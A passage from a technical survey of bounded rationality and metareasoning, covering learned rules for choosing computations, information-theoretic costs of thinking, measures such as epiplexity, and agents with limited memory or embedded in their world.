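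Uncertain deadlines cause similar trouble. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) describes a planner that divides its time among several lines of search, each of which may produce a plan too late to use. Maximising the chance of getting at least one plan in time is NP-hard. If the deadlines are known, dynamic programming solves the problem in reasonable time, as long as the numbers involved aren't too large. Russell and Subramanian's method for lists of procedures has the same limitation.

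These problems become hard to solve partly because there are so many possible beliefs. An agent that can run up to 24 simulations, each of which succeeds or fails, has 20,475 possible records of results if there are two actions and about 131 million if there are five. A computer can still work backwards through all of these, but not through all the possible records for a Go program that runs thousands of simulations per move.

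So Russell and Subramanian had good reason to worry that choosing the best computations can be harder than the original problem. Comparing whole programs avoids the regress, and Thorstad would class this as a reply that judges behaviour by the process that produced it. In practice, the regress ends when the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing its computations without deliberating about the rule. Finding a good rule is also hard, but a designer can do this approximately and in advance, and the agent can then use the same rule for thousands of decisions.

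### Learning the rule in advance

Callaway and colleagues took this approach. If the agent continues optimally after a computation, the computation's benefit lies between its one-step benefit and the benefit of perfect information, both of which are fairly easy to estimate. Their rule estimates this benefit as a weighted average of these two bounds and the benefit of perfect information about only the facts relevant to that computation. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights by testing them on many practice problems.

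In the chess example, the first check has a one-step benefit of 0, and perfect information is worth 0.125. If all the weight is on perfect information and the multiple is 1.5, the estimate is 0.125 − 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. This equals the true value of starting to check, which the one-step rule missed.

Callaway and colleagues tested the learned rule on choosing among two to five uncertain actions, and on planning a path through a branching tree where the agent incurred a penalty for finding out the reward at each point. The scores are average rewards minus the penalty for computation, given per step of the path for planning.

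| Rule for choosing computations | Choosing an action | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow for large trees |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned rule achieved 99.1% of the optimal score on choices and 98.4% on planning problems with trees small enough to solve exactly. The blinkered policy did about as well on choices but worse on planning, where learning about one point on a path affects the value of many plans. A general-purpose deep learning method scored only 0.58 on choices after far more practice, so the learned rule's performance seems to depend heavily on the well-chosen quantities it combines.

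These scores leave out the time spent on metareasoning, which a further experiment included. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each run of a weather simulation covers one city. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20. Before any simulations, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager should evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5% and the expected cost to 1, which only equals the cost of evacuating. A second lowers the expected cost to 0.67, which makes staying the better choice. The first simulation therefore has no one-step value, like the chess player's first check.

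The learned rule took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, while the simulations took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even at a generous 3.6 seconds per choice, metareasoning took no more time in total than one simulation. The rule led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, at every simulation length tested. An even division is a weak baseline, and the comparison did not count the computation used to train the rule. Still, the experiment suggests that metareasoning is worthwhile when the computations being chosen take much longer than choosing them.

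Games make this condition harder to meet, because a single simulation takes little computation. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning to improve UCT, a selection rule for tree search, in the board game Hex. The learned rules beat UCT when the number of computations was small. Hay's family of possible rules includes the one in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, so the theory can describe a strong program's search, but AlphaGo's designers did not derive their rule from it.

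A robot also has to decide where to think. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, simulated a robot that crosses a radioactive area and receives radiation both while planning and while moving. They trained a neural network on 10,000 such problems to decide, at each moment, whether the robot should plan or act, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one run, the robot planned briefly at the start, then moved to a spot with little radiation and planned there for longer. After that, it paused to plan only once more on a path of 80 steps.

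Budd and colleagues measured each method's excess cost, meaning how far its cost exceeded that of a perfect plan that took no time to find. Lin and colleagues' one-step method had 2.4 times as much excess cost as the learned method, and another learned method that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times as much. The one-step method accounts for the radiation at the robot's present location, but not for the chance to think a few steps later, where radiation may be lower. In a second environment, a racetrack with an obstacle that might block the shorter route, the one-step method had 37% more excess cost than the learned method, and the best fixed ratio of planning to acting had 51% more.

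Both environments were designed to reward good timing, so the gains are probably larger than a typical robot would get. The planner also had an accurate model of its surroundings, and the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. Because the network only switches between planning and acting, it can't send the robot to a safe place to think unless the current plan already goes there. Still, the learned controller needs very little computation once trained, and it handles the delayed benefits that the one-step rule can't.

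### Comparing people with the optimal policy

People seem to be good at choosing what to think about. Callaway and colleagues cite an estimate that Garry Kasparov examined about 3 positions per second in his match against the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million. *Resource-rational analysis* uses the same mathematics to study this ability. A researcher specifies which mental operations people can perform and how much time or effort each one takes, solves for the best way of using them, and compares the solution with what people do. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, used this method to explain several well-known biases as efficient shortcuts, but also estimated that people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. In the same work, people planned better after practising with a computer tutor that taught efficient strategies,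 and the benefit carried over to harder problems. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) recounts that Lieder and Griffiths modelled how people learn which strategy suits a problem, and that Callaway and colleagues later treated human planning as a sequence of computations whose value depends on the ones that follow. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses the one-step value to interpret why people give up quickly on some problems while language models keep working. The approach's main weakness is that nobody can directly observe the mental operations or how much time or effort they take. A researcher who chooses them to fit the data can make almost any behaviour look efficient, so the most convincing evidence comes from new predictions. For example, Lieder's method derived a previously unknown shortcut for risky choices, and people turned out to use it often.

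## In what units should the cost of thinking be measured?

The mail sorter's designer counted seconds, Hutter counted steps, and programs for Go and tic-tac-toe count simulations. These all measure how much computing an agent does. Other theories measure information, meaning how far deliberation moves an agent from what it would have done without thinking. Researchers can calculate this from the agent's choices alone, which makes it attractive for studying people.

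### From information to a choice rule

Suppose an agent has eight options and, before thinking, is equally likely to choose any of them. Deliberation might narrow them to four, then two, then one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, set three conditions for the cost of narrowing. It should depend only on the probability that the agent would have landed in the smaller set by chance, it should be higher when that probability is lower, and the costs of successive steps should add up. Only a logarithm meets all three:

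cost = −(1/β) log(probability)

Narrowing eight options to one therefore has three times the cost of narrowing two to one. The number β converts information into utility, and a higher β means a smaller cost per unit of information. Ortega and Braun took the idea from physics, where squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes energy proportional to −log p.

Deliberation usually makes some actions more likely without ruling the others out. Let p<sub>0</sub>(a) be the probability of action a under the agent's default policy, before it thinks, and p(a) the probability afterwards. The information cost is then proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two policies, which is zero if they are the same and grows as they move apart. The agent should choose p to maximise

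Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p<sub>0</sub>(a)]

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the divergence. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to p(a) must be the same for every action:

U(a) − (1/β)(log[p(a)/p<sub>0</sub>(a)] + 1) = constant

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p<sub>0</sub>(a) e<sup>βU(a)</sup> / Z

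where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A designer can also start from a fixed limit on the divergence. As *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains, the solution has the same form, and β takes whatever value keeps the divergence within the limit.

Suppose two actions are equally likely by default, their utilities are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The agent then chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. Its expected utility is 0.73 and its information cost is 0.11, so the net value is 0.62. Without deliberating, it would choose each action half the time, for a net value of 0.5. Always choosing the better action would give a net value of only 0.31, because the information cost would be log 2, or about 0.69.

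If β is 5, the better action's probability rises to 99.3%. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes perfectly rational, and at β = 0 it follows its default. The default matters a lot at moderate values of β. If it gives the better action only a 10% chance, deliberation with β = 1 raises this to 23%, and reaching 73% requires a β of about 3.2.

### The same formula in reinforcement learning

With a uniform default, this is the *softmax* rule, which reinforcement learning researchers have long used to make an agent try actions that don't currently look best. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) applies the trade-off to tasks with many steps. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) notes that reinforcement learning researchers also use the trade-off as adaptive regularisation,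 which keeps a learned policy from changing too much. When developers train language models on human feedback, they commonly add a penalty of the same form for moving away from the original model.

In *KL control*, engineers use the KL divergence to measure how hard a controller pushes a system away from what it would do on its own. Ortega and Braun point out that the randomness in KL control comes from the system, whereas in their theory it comes from the agent's limited resources.

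The formula is useful, but most of these uses don't support the claim that information measures the cost of thinking. For example, a developer who wants a language model to stay close to its original behaviour has good reason to use the penalty even if computing is free.

### Few bits but many steps

The obvious objection is that a choice can take little information but a lot of computing. If Savage's bettor, who has to name a remote digit of π, starts with all ten digits equally likely, naming the right one takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether it is the third digit or the trillionth, though the trillionth takes far more computing. Conversely, an agent that repeats a random 100-bit string it has just received moves 100 bits away from a uniform default, but copying the string takes only about a hundred steps.

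Ortega, Braun and colleagues give the fullest reply in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). They consider an agent that searches a very large, unstructured set by drawing options at random until it hits a target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, so the information −log p is the logarithm of that number. An average of ten draws therefore corresponds to about 3.3 bits, and each further bit doubles the expected number of draws.

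They also give a procedure that follows the choice rule without calculating Z or examining every option. The agent draws an action from its default policy and accepts it with probability

e<sup>β(U(a) − U*)</sup>

where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With the two actions above, the agent always accepts the better one and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. This takes about 1.5 draws on average and produces exactly the 73% and 27% that the formula requires. Many processors can draw at the same time, and the agent can use any action that one of them accepts.

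The number of draws depends on how the options' utilities are spread, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With β = 10, their formula implies about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89. Choosing among a billion policies with the same spread would also take about 19 draws.

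This reply works for the kind of search it describes, but it depends on every option taking the same fixed time to evaluate. The bettor can easily guess a digit, and all the difficulty is in checking it. Most interesting tasks also have structure that a good program can use, as a chess program does when it chooses a move without drawing moves at random until one is acceptable.

Even for random search, measuring thinking in information can favour a different policy from measuring it in draws. If the agent in the simulated choice instead accepts the first policy from the top nineteenth of the range, it still needs about 19 draws, but its average utility rises to 0.95. This simple version of Simon's satisficing is therefore better when thinking is measured in draws. It is worse when thinking is measured in information and β = 10 sets the weight on each bit, because it moves the agent 4.2 bits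 from its default instead of 2.7.

Ortega and Braun had also proved that, as β grows, the choice rule gets closer to picking the best of β random samples. The two methods have to converge, because both settle on the best option in that limit. The theorem doesn't show that they agree when β is small, which is the case that matters for an agent with few resources.

The defence also concerns the regress of deciding how to decide. Ortega and colleagues' agent doesn't reason about the costs of its own deliberation. It searches until its resources run out, and only an outside observer sees its choices as a trade-off between utility and information. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats this as the fundamental difference from Russell's metareasoning. This design avoids the regress, as comparing whole programs does, but the agent can't stop early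 when more thought isn't worthwhile.

Ortega and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between their information costs and ordinary measures of time and memory "is not known". Ortega and Braun had left the same question to future work three years earlier. Until someone answers it, a designer can't work out β from a chip's speed. The theory is still a sound reason to put effort into a good default, because if the default makes a good action a thousand times more likely, a random search for that action is a thousand times shorter.

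### Counting help and work separately

Sunehag, whose contrast between "grasp" and "grind" came up with AIXI*tl*, keeps computation and information as two separate quantities. Work is the computing a system does on a task. Information is the length of any extra help it receives, such as a hint about a chess position. The system's starting state, which might include an opening book or trained weights, stays fixed during a comparison. Four definitions follow:

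- *Least work* is the smallest amount of work that reaches a given level of performance when the help can be at most λ bits long.
- *Work-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest help that lets the system reach that level within a given amount of work.
- *Grasp* is performance across work budgets, as before, but with the limit on help held fixed.
- *Depth* is the least work when the limit on help is the length of the shortest program that produces an acceptable answer, plus a small margin. That program can run for as long as it likes, and its length is measured on a fixed reference machine.

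In Sunehag's example, a checking program accepts exactly one string of n bits. The system receives the first λ bits as help and tries every string that begins with them, in order. In the worst case the right string comes last, so the search takes

2<sup>n − λ</sup> tests

With n = 20 and no help, this is 1,048,576 tests. One bit of help reduces the number to 524,288, ten bits to 1,024, and all 20 bits to one. If the system has time for only 1,000 tests, it needs 11 bits of help, because 10 bits would leave 1,024 strings to test.

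This is also the special case in which Ortega and colleagues' conversion between information and draws works, because each bit halves the search. Sunehag acknowledges that a different method might finish much sooner by using the structure of the checking program.

The example also shows how depth differs from complexity. A short program can try every string, so the right string has a short description however large n is. If n is 100 and the shortest description plus the margin comes to 40 bits, the help can be at most 40 bits long, and the system still has to make at least 2<sup>60</sup> tests, or about 10<sup>18</sup>. Like this string, a table of results for every chess endgame with a few pieces is simple but deep, because the rules of chess determine it completely but working it out takes an enormous calculation. A long random string is the reverse, because it has no short description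 but a system that receives the whole string as help only has to copy it.

Depth is less useful when the answer is short. A chess move takes about a dozen bits to write down, so the permitted help may be enough to specify the move. For such a task, it makes more sense to allow no help and compare how well systems play under different limits on work.

Sunehag treats reliability separately, because a system that can produce an answer may not do so often. Suppose a language model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>k</sup>, which first reaches 90% at k = 22. If training raises the success rate to 40%, five attempts are enough. The two versions of the model could need the same work to write out an answer dictated word by word, yet differ this much in the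 number of attempts they need to find it without dictation. The calculation relies on the checker to pick out a correct answer from the attempts.

### Paying for an ability as well as its use

A system's starting state may include information that reduces the work it has to do, such as the earlier programs that OOPS reused. To measure the value of this information, one changes only that part of the starting state and compares the least work needed before and after the change. The amount of work saved has little to do with how much memory the information takes up.

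One example is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 0 if it matched its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it didn't. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps, T, is a power of two, the cell's final value depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell T places to its right, because the effects of the cells in between cancel out. A program of a few lines can move along the row to that cell and compare the two starting values. Its work grows in proportion to T instead of T<sup>2</sup>, and the program stays the same length as T increases.

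Somebody first had to discover that shortcut. *Acquisition depth* is the depth of the task of producing a state that has a required ability. The requirement specifies which tasks the system must be able to do, how well it must do them, and how much work and help it may use each time. The work of reaching that state is then counted separately from the work of using it. A skill may have a very high acquisition depth when a language model is trained from scratch, but a low one when training starts from a pretrained model.

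This matters for any system that relies on amortised computation. Suppose the training that raised the success rate from 10% to 40% took as much computing as 1.7 million attempts. The training reduces the budget for each problem by 17 attempts, so it takes 100,000 problems to save as much computing as the training used. Russell and Subramanian's calculation for learned procedures left out this kind of up-front computing.

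Sunehag also describes a search for reusable routines that always finishes. It starts with a set of training tasks whose answers a program can check, and an exhaustive method known to solve them all. It then tries every routine up to some maximum length. Because a routine might run forever, the search alternates the routine's steps with those of the exhaustive method and stops when either one produces a correct answer. It adds up all the work for each routine, including the checks, and keeps the routine with the lowest total. The exhaustive method on its own is one of the candidates, so the chosen routine can't take more work than that method on the training tasks.

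The guarantee holds, but the number of routines to search grows exponentially with their length, as in Levin search. There are about two million binary routines of up to 20 bits and about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> of up to 100 bits. The winning routine may also have only memorised the training answers, in which case it won't help on new tasks. Checking can cancel the benefit too. If the system checks the shortcut for the row of cells by simulating every step, the work is again proportional to T<sup>2</sup>. To skip the simulation, it would need a proof that the shortcut is correct.

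The framework describes what a system can do with given amounts of work and help, but it doesn't give designers a practical way to find a better system. Depth is hard to measure because the shortest program for an answer is uncomputable in general. A successful training run puts an upper bound on the work needed to acquire a skill, but proving a lower bound means ruling out every method that takes less work. Comparisons of grasp can also be inconclusive, because one chess engine may be better with a second per move and another with an hour.

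The definitions are more useful for evaluation. A language-model system may improve because its prompt contains a better hint, because it makes more attempts, or because its weights have changed. A single benchmark score can't distinguish these causes. To test whether a new model is better, an evaluator should hold the help in the prompt fixed, count the computing done by any program that retries and checks answers, and compare performance across a range of computing budgets. Anytime performance profiles already show how performance changes with computing time, but they don't separate the effect of help from the effect of more computing.

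### What can a limited observer learn from data?

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *epiplexity*, the most developed recent measure of information for a limited observer. The measure is based on the program that describes a dataset most compactly while running within a time limit T. The description consists of the program and the bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program, and measures the structure the observer can learn. The number of remaining bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks random to that observer.

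Their theorem about pseudorandom generators makes the π objection precise. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. If a 256-bit key produces a million bits, the string contains only 256 bits of information by the classical measure. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, and its epiplexity is close to zero. So a measure that doesn't account for limits on computation can greatly understate how unpredictable a string is in practice.

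Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between the network's loss curve during training and its final loss. This area is small both for very simple data, where the loss drops almost at once, and for pure noise, where it never drops. The estimate isn't rigorous, but it mostly ranks datasets in the same order as a sounder method that usually takes 2 to 10 times as long.

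In one experiment, networks learned to predict a row of cells after 48 updates under three equally short rules. The first rule produced little apparent randomness or learnable structure, the second produced only apparent randomness, and the third produced a good deal of learnable structure. In another experiment, networks trained on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict but gave them higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from this order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and much better at judging who was ahead.

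Less computing can also force an observer to learn more. With enough computing, a network predicting the third rule could apparently learn to simulate every update, which takes only a short program. Networks with less computing had to learn many facts about which patterns appear and how they collide. Sunehag's work-bounded complexity is similar, because a system with less time to work may need longer help.

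Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with high epiplexity should prepare a model better for unfamiliar tasks, but they stress that this isn't guaranteed for any particular task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they described as "largely untested". They trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks, though a result from only five points is suggestive at best.

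They then used epiplexity to decide which kinds of text a model should see more of during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that existing estimates don't provide a signal that takes little compute and that a network can train on directly. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by forecasting how quickly the loss on each kind of text would fall. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing selection method and 42.2% with no selection. These differences are larger than the variation between their three training runs. For models a tenth of that size, the advantage over the existing method was only 0.1 points, which is well within the noise.

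## What can an agent do when it cannot hold a full model of its world?

A chess program that is short of time can still store the whole board, but the web contains far more than an agent using it through a computer terminal could store. Such an agent perceives the pixels on the screen and acts through keystrokes and mouse movements. It can't even keep its full history, which grows with every step. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, worked out what an agent with a fixed-size memory is guaranteed to achieve in a world of any complexity.

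### A memory of fixed size

Their agent compresses its history into one of S internal states. After each action, it computes its next state from the current state, the action and the new observation, then discards the observation. It keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the reward it can expect from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, then corrects that estimate using the reward it receives. It adds a bonus to entries it has rarely updated, so it doesn't neglect any action for long. This is a version of *Q-learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

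Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with some reference policy. The best policy is a poor reference because, in a complex world, an agent might never find out how good it is. Dong and colleagues therefore gave each policy a *reward averaging time*, τ. Over T steps, the policy's expected average reward must be within τ/T of its long-run average, whatever happened before. If τ is 20, a trial of 1,000 steps brings the expected average within 0.02 of the long-run average.

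They also needed a measure of what the agent's memory leaves out. The *distortion*, Δ, is the largest difference in achievable future reward between two histories that the agent maps to the same state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are A actions, the agent's average regret per step is at most

(120√(SA log 2T²) + 5τ) / T<sup>1/5</sup> + 3Δ

plus terms that vanish faster as T grows. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear. Earlier bounds grew with that number, so they were no use for something like the web.

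The agent needs time proportional to τ<sup>5</sup> to compete with policies whose averaging time is τ, so doubling τ multiplies the time needed by 32. Its eventual loss relative to the best possible policy is at most 4Δ. In some environments, every policy that relies only on the agent's internal states loses at least Δ, so the agent's loss there is at most four times the smallest its memory allows. But the designer has to choose the internal states in advance, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice.

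The guarantee is also uninformative until the agent has run for a very long time. With two internal states and two actions, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss, for about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps, or 1,300 years at a million steps per second. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds "tend to be very weak" and don't predict actual performance.

Their example shows how large the gap can be. An agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has an even chance of finishing at each step, while fast service costs $0.50 and always finishes in one step. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, so its table has four entries. Unknown to the agent, the chance of a new customer arriving falls from 100% to about 10% if any of the last 12 customers had to wait longer than one step. Slow service therefore brings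 in about one customer every 11 steps and earns about $0.09 per step, while constant fast service earns $0.50 per step.

Dong and colleagues compared the agent with one that gradually increases its use of fast service if a small increase raises profits. A small increase doesn't help, so the comparison agent never changed its policy. If the station uses fast service 10% of the time, each customer has a 55% chance of finishing in one step, and the chance that 12 in a row do so is less than 0.1%. In 200 simulated runs, the agent with the four-entry table eventually did much better on average, probably because it keeps to one action long enough to serve many customers quickly in a row.

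The theorem doesn't explain this success. A single slow service takes roughly 110 steps to drop out of the last 12 services, so two histories that end with a customer at the station can differ by about $50 in future profit. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the distortion is still above 30, and the bound allows a loss of three times that much per step. Evidently, a crude memory can be good enough for a task even when its worst-case distortion is very large.

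### Why a small agent might never finish learning

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue that a small agent in a complex world does not fit most theories of learning, in which regret shrinks towards zero as the agent finds out what it needs to know. They define the agent's objective as the highest long-run average reward it can get with limited computation per step. This resembles bounded optimality, except that it does not specify the machine.

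Suppose an agent predicts electricity prices, which follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large neural network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A network too small to hold both does better if it learns the summer pattern each summer and replaces it with the winter pattern each winter, even though the patterns themselves never change. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a person who relearns how to fill in the same tax form every year. Forgetting is harmless if the agent won't need the information again, and may be worthwhile if the agent can relearn it quickly.

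They also give an example in which a small agent's regret never disappears. The agent predicts a bit that flips at each step with a fixed but unknown probability p, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. An agent with plenty of memory soon learns which, and predicts correctly 90% or 70% of the time, for an average of 80%. An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest bit but not what it has learned about p. Since the average chance of a flip is 40%, it always predicts no flip, and is right 90% or 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. The 20-point difference remains however long the agent runs.

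Storing the latest bit is not always the best use of a one-bit memory, although Kumar and colleagues state that it is. Suppose p, the chance that each bit differs from the one before, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Predicting from the latest bit is then right only half the time on average. An agent can do better, still with one bit of memory, by predicting 0 after every correct prediction of 1 and predicting 1 at all other times. This rule is right 86% of the time when p is 0.9 and 29% when p is 0.1, for an average of about 58%. Their main point holds, because an agent with enough memory would be right 90% of the time. The example also shows that the best program can be hard to guess even for the smallest machine.

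A small agent can lose information by discarding something it will need later (*forgetting*) or by failing to absorb something new (*implasticity*). Kumar and colleagues proved that these two losses account for all the error that comes from an incomplete memory. They illustrated the trade-off between them with an agent that tracks a drifting quantity from noisy readings. At each step, the agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of the latest error. Raising α generally increases forgetting and reduces implasticity.

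The best learning rate, α, depends on how fast the quantity drifts. With a noise level of 0.5, the best α is about 0.59 if the quantity keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and about 0.25 if it keeps 99%. Kumar and colleagues proved that the best α doesn't depend on how much information the agent can store, so at least in this simple case, a designer could choose α to suit the environment and ignore the size of the memory. However, if the memory rounds every estimate with a fixed amount of noise, the best α depends on that amount. When the researchers tested a standard method for automatically adjusting α under a limit on stored information, it settled on the wrong value. Their corrected version found the right one, but it needed the rate of drift as an input, and they didn't count the memory needed for the adjustment itself.

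Their objective also has the weakness that an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps and well afterwards gets the same long-run average as one that performs well throughout. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this matters less when learning never ends, because a slow learner keeps losing reward, but designers would presumably still want to check early performance separately.

### Is the world always bigger than the agent?

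Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't learn a fixed optimal solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. The hypothesis is hard to test because researchers usually work with small simulated worlds. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticized existing tests for changing in unnatural ways and not reflecting how much larger the world is than the agent.

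In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) propose placing the agent inside its world instead of capping its memory. They object that such caps are arbitrary and often hard to measure. A cap also prevents researchers from studying what happens when the agent grows, although larger models have been a major source of progress. Their example is the Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent, and the world would be larger than the patch at any size.

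An agent that cannot fully model its world still needs a goal, and Lewandowski and colleagues propose *interactivity*. It measures how much knowing the agent's past behaviour shortens the shortest program that prints its future behaviour. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because that program is already short, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help shorten the program. They suggest that a high score indicates an ability to keep adapting.

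Under this definition, an agent can score highly without adapting to anything. For example, it could store a random string of 1,000 bits and recite it repeatedly. A program that prints the next 1,000 bits must be about 1,000 bits long without access to the past, but can be very short with it, so the agent scores nearly 1,000.

The version they use in practice avoids this problem. It measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy whose predictor is frozen. An agent that had already learned its recitation would score zero. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. But that follows almost directly from the definition, since an agent that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary task, such as predicting prices, has to learn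 forever.

In their experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep producing behaviour that it could learn to predict but couldn't predict already. When a deep linear network, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights, chose the actions, it produced a slowly changing wave and kept its score up. Adding layers raised the score much more than widening them did. An ordinary nonlinear deep network soon collapsed into actions with no predictable structure, which suggests that the networks most developers use may be poorly suited to learning indefinitely. The experiment isn't evidence about the big world hypothesis itself, because the agent had no outside world to learn about.

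### When has a bounded agent converged?

It is unclear what it means for an agent to converge if it never stops learning. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as a finite set of internal states with one rule for choosing actions and another for moving between states. Everything that changes as the agent learns, including the weights of a neural network, is part of its state.

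Abel and colleagues then find the smallest number of states needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour from now on. They say the behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall. Suppose an agent with 1,000 states experiments with two slot machines and eventually plays only the left one. An agent with one state could then replace it.

The number of states an agent still needs is a whole number that never rises and can't go below one, so it must eventually stop falling. Every bounded agent therefore converges in this sense, including the small price predictor that relearns its task every season. The price predictor differs from the slot-machine player in how many states it still needs at the end.

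Abel and colleagues proved that an agent's performance can converge before or after its behaviour does. To judge whether performance has converged, they compare the reward the agent can expect each time it returns to the same internal state. A thermostat, for example, has two states, on and off, and follows the same rule from its first day. But "on" may lead to a comfortable room in October and a cold one in January. As long as this difference remains, the thermostat's state leaves out something that affects its success.

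A designer can use this to diagnose a poor memory. If the same internal state keeps leading to very different results, the agent may need to store something else. Abel and colleagues left the problem of estimating either quantity efficiently to future work, so for now this is mostly a guide to what to look for.

### When the agent is part of the world

An agent can't model its world completely, both because the world is too large and because it contains the agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world in which another AIXI responds to its moves. An agent with limited computing power has a similar problem. If it tests every environment program that runs within some time limit, its own calculation takes longer than that limit, so its hypotheses exclude any program that simulates the agent step by step.

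Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), dropped the separation between agent and world. In their definition, the universe runs the agent's program and can alter or destroy it. From the programs within a length limit, the designer chooses the initial program with the highest expected utility, given the designer's beliefs about how the universe works. A program that computes for too long misses opportunities to act, and one that damages its own hardware loses any utility it would have gained later.

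Orseau and Ring's standard is bounded optimality with the universe in place of the machine, and it covers limits that Russell and Subramanian's definition leaves out, such as a processor that wears out. But it doesn't provide a method for designing agents, and with a universal prior over possible universes, nobody can compute even one program's score. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that this line of work doesn't study how an agent should learn when its capacity is limited.

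*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead has the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. If one of them describes the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when other agents are learning at the same time. Ensuring that the hypotheses include the true universe is the grain-of-truth problem that Kim and Lee also faced, and the framework likewise solves it with a hypothetical reflective oracle.

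An agent that predicts itself can use its own choices as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of the same program play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent believes there is a probability q that its copy will make the same choice, its expected score is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for betraying. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

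This calculation is invalid in orthodox game theory because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. The embedded framework follows *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. But an agent that models the world as separate from itself can't represent the connection between the two choices.

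The framework's main theorem is that, when the true universe is among their hypotheses, such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each one responds as well as possible given its beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody tries, as AIXI's can be. The agents are also uncomputable, because they need a universal prior and an oracle. The framework shows that a consistent account of mutual prediction exists, but not how much of it would hold on a real machine.

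### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer dropped the requirement that an agent have a true hypothesis in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists only of a recommended option and a promised reward for each round, so it doesn't have to describe the world.

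The theory counts an agent as rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
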